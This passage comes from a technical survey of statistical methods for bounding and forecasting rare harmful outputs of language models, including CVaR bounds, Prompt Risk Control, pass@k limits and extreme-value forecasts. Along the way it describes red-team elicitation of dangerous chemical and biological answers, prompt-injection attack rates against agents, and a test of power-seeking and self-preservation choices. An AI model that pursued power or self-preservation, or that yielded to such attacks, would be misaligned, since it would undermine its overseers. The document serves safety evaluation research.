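How tight the result is depends on the limits chosen in the second step. Snell and colleagues use a statistic by Berk and Jones that sets each limit according to how much that sorted score varies, which makes the band narrow near the top. They also introduce a truncated version for CVaR that drops the low scores that have no effect on the tail and applies the whole 5% error allowance to the rest. If an evaluator kept only the largest score, 1 − b_n would be 3/n, the share from which the floor was derived. If the band also covers other scores, 1 − b_n must be somewhat larger.

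One experiment bounded the errors of an image model that lists the objects in a photograph, over 1,000 random trials. The actual CVaR was about 0.21. A band of uniform width guaranteed only that it was below 0.97. The Berk–Jones band lowered this bound to 0.45, and the truncated version lowered it to 0.42, which is still about twice the actual value. For the mean, a specialised method guaranteed a value below 0.055, when the actual value was 0.048.

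Because the limits hold jointly, the same sample supports bounds on several measures, even if the evaluator chooses the measure after seeing the data. Choosing among several models or settings requires looser bounds. To cover 20 candidates at once, Snell and colleagues would give each a twentieth of the 5% error allowance, which raises the 3 in the floor to ln(400), or about 6.

Later methods account for tail risk during training. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) tunes a model while controlling its CVaR directly. Its guarantee holds only if the losses are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and change in only one direction as the control setting increases.

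### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies these bounds to language models. The method takes a set of candidate system prompts, the instructions a developer places before each user query, and keeps those whose risk is, with high confidence, below a chosen limit.

In their chatbot test, they compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries, using one program to score the answers for toxicity and another to score them for helpfulness. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of answers score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. On fresh test data, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit. Its answer at the 92.5th percentile for toxicity explained how to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The most helpful prompt that passed the risk check stayed within the limit.

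This test controls a quantile, so up to 7.5% of answers, about 260 in the sample, can have the maximum toxicity score. The sample would also support a CVaR bound at α = 0.925, where the floor is about 0.01 before correcting for the 20 candidates. At α = 0.999, the tail count is 3.5 and the floor would be 0.86.

Zollo and colleagues also examined what happens when the sample comes from the wrong population. They had 40,000 scored answers to ordinary queries and wanted to bound the median toxicity on 38,961 red-team queries, whose scores they treated as missing. They trained a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of query was among the red-team queries than among the ordinary ones. They then kept each ordinary query with probability proportional to its estimate, and widened the bound to allow for errors in the estimates.

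| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, without correction | 0.00078 |
| Bound after correction | 0.01541 |
| Actual value on red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound fails, but only slightly. The corrected bound holds but is about 19 times the actual value, even for the median, which is far easier to estimate than the tail. The correction also assumes that the ordinary queries include every kind of query the red team sends. A type of attack with no counterpart in the scored data would break that assumption.

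### Harm without a maximum

All of these CVaR bounds use a maximum score. Without one, a distribution-free upper bound is impossible even for the mean.

Suppose 10,000 sampled outputs cause no loss. Each output may still have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. The mean loss is then 1,000 dollars per output, but the sample has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Whatever finite bound an evaluator proposes, a large enough loss would push the mean above that bound without changing the chance that the sample misses the failure. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that, over all distributions with a finite mean, any method that always returns a finite upper bound on the mean has a worst-case coverage of zero. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*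 (Chen, 2023) sets out the proof, which also covers evaluators who decide during the test how many outputs to draw.

CVaR is never lower than the mean, so any upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on the mean. No distribution-free upper bound on the mean exists, so none exists for CVaR. The same is true of every spectral risk measure, since giving more weight to worse outcomes cannot lower the average.

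An evaluator can bound a quantile without assuming the shape of the tail. The largest of n sampled losses is a valid 95% upper confidence bound on the 99% quantile once n reaches 299, and on the 99.9% quantile once n reaches 2,995. To bound the mean or CVaR, the evaluator has to assume something more, such as a maximum loss or a limit on how heavy the tail is. If a judge scores outputs from 0 to 1, the scores have a maximum, but that doesn't limit the damage the outputs could cause.

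### More prompts cannot replace more rollouts

An attacker can send the same prompt thousands of times, so an evaluator may want to know the chance that a random prompt produces harm at least once in k attempts. Capability benchmarks use the equivalent measure, called pass@k, for success instead of harm.

Suppose an evaluator draws m rollouts from each prompt. If k is no larger than m, the evaluator can directly estimate the chance that at least one of k rollouts is harmful. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that for larger k the counts of harmful rollouts do not in general determine this chance, however many prompts the evaluator tests.

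For example, one rollout per prompt (m = 1) cannot distinguish the earlier models A and B. They have the same overall harm rate, but A's harm is spread over all prompts, while B's is confined to one prompt in a thousand. Over 1,000 attempts at a random prompt, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63% for A and 0.1% for B. For every larger m, there are other pairs of models that m rollouts per prompt cannot distinguish.

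The general argument starts from the chance of no harm in k attempts,

R(k) = E[(1 − p(x))^k],

where the average runs over the population of prompts. Multiplied out, this contains the averages of p(x), p(x)², and so on up to p(x)^k. The chance of seeing c harmful rollouts out of m is proportional to the average of p(x)^c (1 − p(x))^(m−c), which contains no power above m. So the counts fix the first m averages and leave the higher ones open. Testing more prompts makes the first m averages more precise but adds no information about the next one.

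The limit does not apply if the first two averages show that every prompt has the same elicitation probability p(x), because R(k) then follows for every k. Forecasters who use beta-binomial or extreme-value models avoid this limit by assuming a shape for the missing part of the distribution.

To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used data that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 mathematics or programming problems. They calculated what an evaluator could conclude about the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row from only 16 or 64 attempts per problem, if the number of problems were unlimited.

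| Problem set and model | Chance that 1,000 attempts all fail | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.067 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.066 to 0.068 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.031 | 0.00003 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.032 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0048 | 0.0021 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.78 | 0.71 |

With 16 attempts, the top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom for CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH. With 64 attempts, the ranges are narrow. The width depends on where the elicitation probabilities lie. Singh and Singh constructed problem sets that have matching coarse summaries of difficulty but ranges whose widths differ by many orders of magnitude.

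When success stands for harm, the factor of 2,600 applies to the chance of no harm. The same range, expressed as the chance of harm within 1,000 attempts, runs only from 92% to nearly 100%. The widest relative range for the chance of harm is for CodeContests, from 22% to 50%. However, solving these problems is common, while red-team prompts mostly produce harmless outputs. When harm is rare, the range for the chance of harm, which is what matters for safety, can be wide.

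Singh and Singh give a simple bound that shows this and also allows for a limited number of prompts. Let a and b be the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that a prompt produces no harm in m rollouts. Then for k of at least m,

a^(k/m) ≤ R(k) ≤ b.

The upper limit holds because extra attempts cannot raise the chance of no harm. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. If X = (1 − p(x))^m, then (1 − p(x))^k = X^(k/m). When k/m is at least 1, the average of X^(k/m) is at least as large as the average of X raised to the power k/m.

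Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts with 100 rollouts each, and 980 prompts produce no harm. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of no harm in 100 rollouts runs from about 0.969 to 0.988. For k = 10,000, the exponent k/m is 10,000/100 = 100, and 0.969^100 is about 0.04. The chance that a random prompt produces no harm in 10,000 attempts therefore lies between about 0.04 and 0.99, so the chance of at least one harmful output lies between about 1% and 96%.

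More prompts would remove only part of this gap. Even if the evaluator knew that the chance of no harm in 100 rollouts was exactly 0.98, two explanations would remain. If 2% of prompts always elicit harm and the rest never do, R(10,000) is 0.98. If every prompt has an elicitation probability of about 0.0002, R(10,000) is 0.98^100, or 0.13. The full counts for the 20 harmful prompts can rule out some explanations, but the large uncertainty is about the other 980. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing nothing harmful in 100 rollouts and a 63% chance of producing harm in 10,000.

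### Can testing certify extreme reliability?

Engineers of safety-critical software faced these limits decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and that single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

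Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses beliefs about the failure rate as a prior distribution and updates it with the test results. For a system with a constant but unknown failure rate, they used a gamma distribution with parameters a and b as the prior. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is

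((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

Littlewood and Strigini represent an assessor's initial ignorance by a = 1 and b = 0. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Similarly, if a language model has produced 10,000 harmless outputs, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will all be harmless, and about a 1% chance that all outputs will be harmless on a day with a million queries. Littlewood and Strigini add that every repair may introduce a new fault, which only another long failure-free run could rule out. Developers who retrain a model after red-teaming face the same difficulty.

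Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because many copies can produce outputs in parallel. To show that the harm rate is below one in a billion, an evaluator needs about 3 billion harmless outputs. Generating that many is conceivable, since it is little more than a day of ChatGPT messages at the mid-2025 volume. But each output has to be judged, and a judge that misses one harmful output in ten could let through more harm than the test was meant to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made this point about software in general. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and doubts about the test equipment and the "test oracle", which decides whether an output is correct, had become more important. They thought the limit on what can be validated depends on the system and the available evidence, and they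 rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

One reply to these arguments is that test results are rarely the only evidence. Developers may know how earlier versions behaved, what safeguards surround the model, or why a certain failure is unlikely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should include such knowledge openly in the prior: "It is better to be candid than conservative". Even priors meant to be neutral can lead to different estimates. After 10,000 harmless outputs, a uniform prior gives an expected harm rate of about 1 in 10,000, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard neutral choice, gives about 1 in 20,000.

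An informative prior can greatly lower the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs. If an evaluator counts 90,000 harmless outputs from the previous version of a model as if they came from the current one, the bound falls from 3/10,000 to 3/100,000. Nine tenths of the evidence then depends on the assumption that the two versions are alike, and a reader who doubts this can use the 3/10,000 bound instead.

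A good record by itself supports only modest confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an assessor who began with no opinion of the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, the probability is 6/7, or about 86%.

An assessor may also be unwilling to specify a complete prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask only for the probabilities that the failure rate lies in certain ranges, and then find the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the harm rate is at most one in a million and has no view about the other 10%. The worst-case probability that the next 10,000 outputs are all harmless is 89% before any test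 and 96% after a test of 10,000 harmless outputs. The least favourable prior for the 96% figure puts the other 10% at a harm rate of about one in 14,000, which the test has a fair chance of missing but which is still high enough to cause harm later. After the same test, the worst-case probability that the next million outputs are all harmless is about one in three, mainly because even a rate of one in a million would usually produce some harm in that many outputs.

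Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable prior depends on the number of future outputs and on the quantity the assessor wants to bound, so each claim needs its own calculation. Their results also assume independent outputs, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

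## Benchmarks that score models by their worst responses

Some published evaluations rank language models by tail scores. An early example, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023), combined eight automatic metrics into one quality score per answer and compared models by CVaR at every tail level. Flan-T5 came close to last in this ranking but sixth by mean win rate, a leaderboard measure of how often one model beats the others. Nitsure and colleagues take this as a warning against averages, but a win rate does not measure how badly a model loses, and Flan-T5 also came close to last when they compared quantiles with no extra weight on the tail.

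### How SHARP builds its score

The most detailed example is *SHARP* (Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles; Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and collected one response per prompt from each model. Three language models judged the responses, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. SHARP calculates its score in five steps.

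1. Each judge answers yes/no questions and gives ratings from 1 to 10. Fixed formulas turn these into four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether the response is factually sound).
2. For each dimension, the three judges' scores x are combined as 0.2·ln(average of e^(x/0.2)), which lies between their average and their maximum. If one judge gives 1 and the others give 0, the result is 0.78.
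3. The four combined scores h give an "any-harm" score, H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄). Four middling scores of 0.5 already give H = 0.94.
4. A logarithm stretches this scale. The log-risk L is the sum of −ln(1 − h + ε) over the four dimensions, where ε is one in a million.
5. The model's main score is the CVaR of L at α = 0.95, the average over its worst 45 or so prompts.

The product in the third step would give the probability of at least one failure if the four h values were probabilities of independent failures. Abhishek and colleagues don't claim that the values are probabilities or that the failures are independent, and the dimensions are strongly correlated, with averages from 0.64 to 0.89 depending on the model. One bad response can therefore count several times. They reply that the correlations drop to between 0.01 and 0.48 among the worst 5% of prompts. But selecting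 prompts by their total score alone lowers the correlations, because a prompt with a low score on one dimension gets into the group only if it scores high on another.

### Do the averages hide severe failures?

Abhishek and colleagues argue that in areas such as hiring, health care and criminal justice, a few severe failures matter more than typical behaviour, and that two models with the same average can differ in how bad those failures are. They propose that users set a maximum acceptable CVaR and exclude every model above it, whatever its average.

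The argument is sound in principle, but the results give it little support. The table shows each model's mean and CVaR of log-risk, with half the width of the 95% bootstrap interval expressed as a percentage of each estimate.

| Model | Mean | Half-width | CVaR, α = 0.95 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 17% | 1.69 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 13% | 3.50 | 10% |
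| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 14% | 3.78 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 13% | 3.87 | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 13% | 3.90 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 11% | 4.52 | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 9% | 5.29 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 9% | 5.73 | 12% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 9% | 5.99 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 8% | 7.93 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 7% | 8.40 | 20% |

The abstract of *SHARP* reports more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk, but no such pair appears here. When two models' means are within 10% of each other, their CVaRs differ by at most 13%, and every pair with a twofold difference in CVaR has at least a 2.8-fold difference in the mean. The means are also more spread out in relative terms. The highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, compared with 5 times for CVaR.

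The two rankings differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude's mean is slightly lower and its CVaR is slightly higher. The CVaR difference is 0.28, which would be about one standard error if the two estimates were independent.

Abhishek and colleagues use a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, as their example of a "decision flip", in which tail risk orders models differently from the mean. However, these two models are in the same order on both measures, ranking seventh and eighth, with DeepSeek-Chat 7% worse on the mean and 8% worse on CVaR. The CVaR difference is 0.449, with a 95% interval from −0.229 to 1.250, so the data don't establish which model has the higher tail risk.

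### How precise are the scores?

For Llama 3.1 405B, the relative half-width rises from 7% for the mean to 20% for CVaR, as expected when an estimate uses 45 prompts instead of 901. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rises only from 17% to 21%, and for five of the 11 models, the relative half-width is smaller for CVaR than for the mean.

The mean is imprecise for the safer models because most of their responses score close to zero. The worst 5% of prompts account for 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk, compared with 19% for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude's mean therefore already depends largely on the tail, so switching to CVaR loses little precision.

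The uncertainty in a CVaR estimate also depends on how much scores vary within the tail. Working back from the intervals with the large-sample formula gives an effective standard deviation per tail prompt of about 1.1 for gpt-oss-120b and 5.6 for Llama 3.1 405B, a fivefold difference, although their CVaRs differ by a factor of only 1.6. A few extreme scores probably account for much of Llama's uncertainty, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow in such cases.

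To compare two models, Abhishek and colleagues resampled the same prompts for both and computed a 95% interval for the difference in CVaR. The interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs, without a correction for multiple comparisons. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one model tends to score higher than the other on the same prompt, used all 901 prompts and detected a difference in 48 pairs, even after correcting for the 55 comparisons.

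Changing α barely altered the ranking. The published rank correlations at α = 0.90 and α = 0.975 each correspond to a single swap of neighbouring models. Some of this stability is automatic, since the worst 2.5% of prompts are also among the worst 5% and 10%. At α = 0.99, which was not tested, each score would depend on nine prompts.

### The severity scale shapes the tail

On the any-harm scale, 10 of the 11 models have a CVaR between 0.962 and 0.998. They look almost equally bad because the scale ends at 1. On the log-risk scale, the same 10 models range from 3.5 to 8.4. Abhishek and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it also changes the order of some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher any-harm CVaR than Qwen3 235B (0.971 against 0.967) but a lower log-risk CVaR (3.87 against 3.90).

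Transforming the scores in a way that preserves their order cannot change which model has the worse 99th percentile. It can change which has the worse average, because an average depends on how far apart the transformed scores are. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning models, reports quantiles of harm probability up to the 99th percentile. With 700 test prompts, however, only about seven lie above that point.

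In SHARP, the constant ε caps log-risk, which would otherwise be infinite at a score of 1. With ε at one in a million, each dimension can contribute at most 13.8. Going from a score of 0 to 0.999 adds 6.9, as does going from 0.999 to 1. If ε were one in a billion, the maximum would be 20.7. Abhishek and colleagues tried other tail levels and ways of weighting the judges, but report no results for other values of ε.

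A response can reach the maximum score even if no judge gives it a top rating. Suppose all three judges rate its bias 9 out of 10 for both severity and impact, find the bias explicit and directed at overlapping groups, and flag two of seven bias categories. The formula gives 1.02, which is capped at 1, so bias contributes 13.8 to the log-risk. If one judge gives 8 for severity and impact, the combined score is 0.974 and the contribution falls to 3.6. Lowering two of one judge's ratings by one point on a single response therefore changes the model's CVaR by about 0.23, half the gap in the "decision flip".

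Toxicity classifiers show the same effect. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored responses from four models to 30,000 prompts each with Detoxify, a program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The tail index ξ fitted to these scores was between 0.91 and 1.21. A value above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. Many toxic responses had scores just below 1, which distorted the fit. After Zhou transformed each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), the estimates at a higher threshold were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail.

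For scores near 1, this transformation is almost identical to SHARP's. It makes the fit valid, but it can't recover differences in severity that the classifier didn't measure. Detoxify gave 0.9951 to a football fan's obscene complaint about a losing team and 0.9978 to a passage quoting an argument with a driver. SHARP's formula would turn these into 5.3 and 6.1, but the 0.8 gap has no clear meaning.

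Finer human-made scales have a related weakness. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded factual errors by 21 models from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and measured how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Merging the nine levels into seven produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.43 with the original, and merging them into five reduced the correlation to 0.16. The results also depended on where the tail was set to begin. Among models that use all their parameters for every query, larger ones had heavier tails when an algorithm chose a cutoff for each model, but lighter tails when Wang used a cutoff of 1.5 for all.

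### Tails over repeated outputs

SHARP identifies the worst prompts from a single response to each, whereas *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) measures the worst of several responses to the same prompt. Each model answered each of 60 clinical cases ten times, and the "worst at k" score is the expected quality of the worst of k answers. This is a spectral measure within each case, with weight φ(u) = k·u^(k−1). At k = 10, scores fell by two thirds for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 235B and by about one third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model. Because there are only ten answers per case, the score at k = 10 depends entirely on the worst answer to each case.

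*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a spectral risk measure to agents while they are running. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email or file access. Before each step, the method samples 200 candidate outputs, assigns each a numerical penalty, and computes a weighted average of the highest penalties at α = 0.95. If the result exceeds what remains of a risk budget for the whole task, the agent must try another action.

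Each tail score is therefore computed from about ten candidate outputs for one step. The weight φ(u) is proportional to e^u and rises by only 5% between u = 0.95 and u = 1, so the measure is nearly the same as CVaR. Yet when Pan and colleagues removed the weighting, the success rate of attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's request rose from 40% to 68% for GPT-4o. Weights this close to equal can change a tail average by at most about 2.5%, so something else must explain most of the increase.

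The costs again come from a hand-made scale. The rules give each action a base cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on its risk category, then multiply it by factors such as 1.8 for sending data over a network. A "critical" network action therefore has a rule-based cost of at least 21.6, which exceeds the total budget of 20, while a "high" one can have a cost of 10.8. A language model's risk rating then adjusts the result.

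Pan and colleagues give no intervals for the tail scores. They do test the filter's effect on attacks, and the reductions are statistically significant. Averaged over four models, the success rate of the same kind of attack fell from 77% to 45%. This is good evidence that the filter works on those benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the tail scores estimate risk accurately.

### Tiers, but not rates

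Abhishek and colleagues recommend reading SHARP as a set of risk tiers. The intervals suggest four tiers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, then the five models from Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4o, then gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large, and finally the two Llama models. All six of their ambiguous pairs fall within one of these tiers. The means produce the same four groups, so here the tail score mostly confirms the ordinary ranking.

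A cutoff inside a tier is much less reliable. With a maximum CVaR of 4, five models would qualify based on their point estimates, but only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have intervals entirely below 4.

The tiers apply only to these 901 prompts, with one response to each. They do not measure how often a model causes harm in use, as Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge. The "worst 5%" is 5% of a collection assembled to provoke bias, and CVaR always averages over that share, however often the model fails. A low score may also mean that the model refused to answer.

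To test whether a tail measured on one set of prompts predicts severe errors on another, Wang fitted the tail to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only four of the 21 models, and it was too low for the other 17. The tails had similar slopes on both sets, but the hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

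## Experiments in forecasting beyond the observed tail

Unlike Wang, most forecasters of rare harm draw prompts from a single population and vary only how many the model receives. To estimate outcomes worse than any in the sample, they have to assume a shape for the tail beyond the sample. The usual assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which hydrologists use for floods and insurers for very large claims.

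### Why the largest values follow a few shapes

Let F(x) be the probability that one outcome is at most x. The probability that the largest of n independent outcomes is at most x is then F(x)^n. The maximum tends to increase as n grows, but after a suitable shift and rescaling its distribution often converges to a fixed limit. The three examples below cover the possible limits.

- For exponential losses with mean 1, the chance that the maximum is at most ln n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)). This limit is the Gumbel distribution.
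- For Pareto losses with exponent 3, the chance that the maximum is at most n^(1/3)·x is (1 − x^(−3)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x^(−3)), a Fréchet distribution.
- For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the maximum is at most 1 − x/n is (1 − x/n)^n, which tends to e^(−x). The gap below the ceiling follows a Weibull distribution.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem shows that if the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution, it belongs to one of these three families. The sign of the tail index ξ determines which one. Heavy tails have a positive ξ (1/3 for these Pareto losses), exponential and normal tails have ξ = 0, and a negative ξ means the losses have an upper bound. Many distributions share the same limit because it depends only on how fast the probability of exceeding a high level falls as the level rises.

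Yes/no harm scores have no such limit, since their maximum is always 0 or 1. The forecasts below therefore start from elicitation probabilities, which vary continuously.

A single maximum is a wasteful summary of a sample, so forecasters usually work with every outcome above some high threshold u. By a second theorem, due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, the excesses over u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

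P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0, where σ sets the scale. The forecaster chooses u, fits ξ and σ to the excesses, and extends the curve. If the target outcome is s times rarer than the threshold, its forecast is

q ≈ u + σ(s^ξ − 1)/ξ,

or u + σ ln s when ξ = 0.

The error grows with s. Suppose 100 observations lie above the threshold, the true tail is exponential and σ is 1. The standard error of the fitted ξ is about 0.1, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2. The table shows how far above the threshold the forecast lies for three values of ξ in that range, with σ held at 1. It also shows the standard error of the forecast in a large-sample approximation.

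| Times rarer than the threshold | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 | Standard error, ξ fitted | Standard error, ξ = 0 assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 | 1.8 | 0.70 |

The choice of shape parameter ξ hardly affects forecasts for events ten times rarer, but for events a thousand times rarer, the highest forecast is four times the lowest, and 100 observations are too few to show which forecast is right. Assuming ξ = 0 gives a much smaller standard error, but only because the calculation then leaves out the uncertainty about ξ.

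### Extreme-value estimates of CVaR

The same fit gives an estimate of CVaR for any ξ below 1:

CVaR ≈ q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ).

Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the worst 1,000 of 10,000 Pareto losses with exponent 3 lowers the relative error of CVaR at α = 0.999 from 21% to about 13%. At α = 0.9999, where the ordinary estimate is the largest loss, the fit still has a relative error of about 21%. These test conditions favor the method because Pareto losses follow the fitted shape exactly above any threshold.

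Real losses follow the generalized Pareto curve only approximately, and the approximation worsens as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the estimate less noisy by adding data, but also more biased. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, separate two sources of this bias. The true tail differs from the curve, and fitting ξ and σ to data that don't quite follow the curve shifts both parameters. They derive a formula for each error, estimate the error from the sample and subtract it. In their simulations, the corrected estimator outperformed its competitors and worked with a much lower threshold.

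Troop and colleagues also give a confidence interval whose coverage is correct in large samples. Unlike the usual intervals, it works when ξ is 1/2 or more. But it applies only to heavy tails with ξ between 0 and 1, so it can't be used for harm scores with a maximum. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) derives the approximation above for light and bounded tails as well, so it is more relevant to such scores.

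### A straight line through the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts of a deployment. They work from a much smaller evaluation set of m prompts from the same population. Their "Gumbel-tail" method has five steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation prompt.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms.
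3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the fraction of prompts above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction as a function of ψ, by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n and convert the score back to a probability.

Probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the conversion removes both limits. A probability of one in a billion becomes −3.0, one in a thousand becomes −1.9, one half becomes 0.37, and 99% becomes 4.6. Zhou had to transform toxicity scores for the same reason.

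If the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the chance that it exceeds x is nearly linear in x when x is large. With location μ and scale β, that chance is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β). For large x, ε is tiny and the chance is about ε, so its logarithm is about −(x−μ)/β. The chance that the highest score among N prompts exceeds a high x is about N times the chance for one prompt, so the logarithm for a single prompt follows a line with the same slope, lower by log N.

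Write S(ψ) for the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, and the line as log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative. One prompt in n exceeds the score Q(n), so

−log n = aQ(n) + b,

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Since p = exp(−e^(−ψ)), the forecast probability satisfies −log p = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a). The negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of prompts.

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last step, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign. Suppose the fitted line puts the one-in-100 prompt at p = 10⁻⁹ and the one-in-1,000 prompt at 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in n, from 9 to 6, then to 4 for 10,000 prompts and 2.67 for 100,000. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%. The printed formula would give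 99.7%, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint that wasn't used to calculate the results.

The method has two weaknesses that are visible before any test. First, fixing the Gumbel shape assumes that ξ = 0 for the scores. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with language model training, where the loss falls as a power of the amount of optimisation, since picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the assumption but does not prove it. Second, ten points are very few. Even if the tail in the example is exactly straight and the forecaster uses the most efficient fit, the range within one standard error of the 0.2% forecast is about 0.01% to 1.6%.

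### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, meant to draw out the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The comparison method fitted a normal curve to all the scores ψ, which makes −log p log-normal. It therefore extrapolated from typical prompts instead of the worst ones.

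The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last row comes from a separate test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different system prompts.

| Forecast | Quantity measured | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Probability of a fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
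| Fraction of prompts above a threshold | Probability of a keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | Probability of a fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability | Probability of the misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

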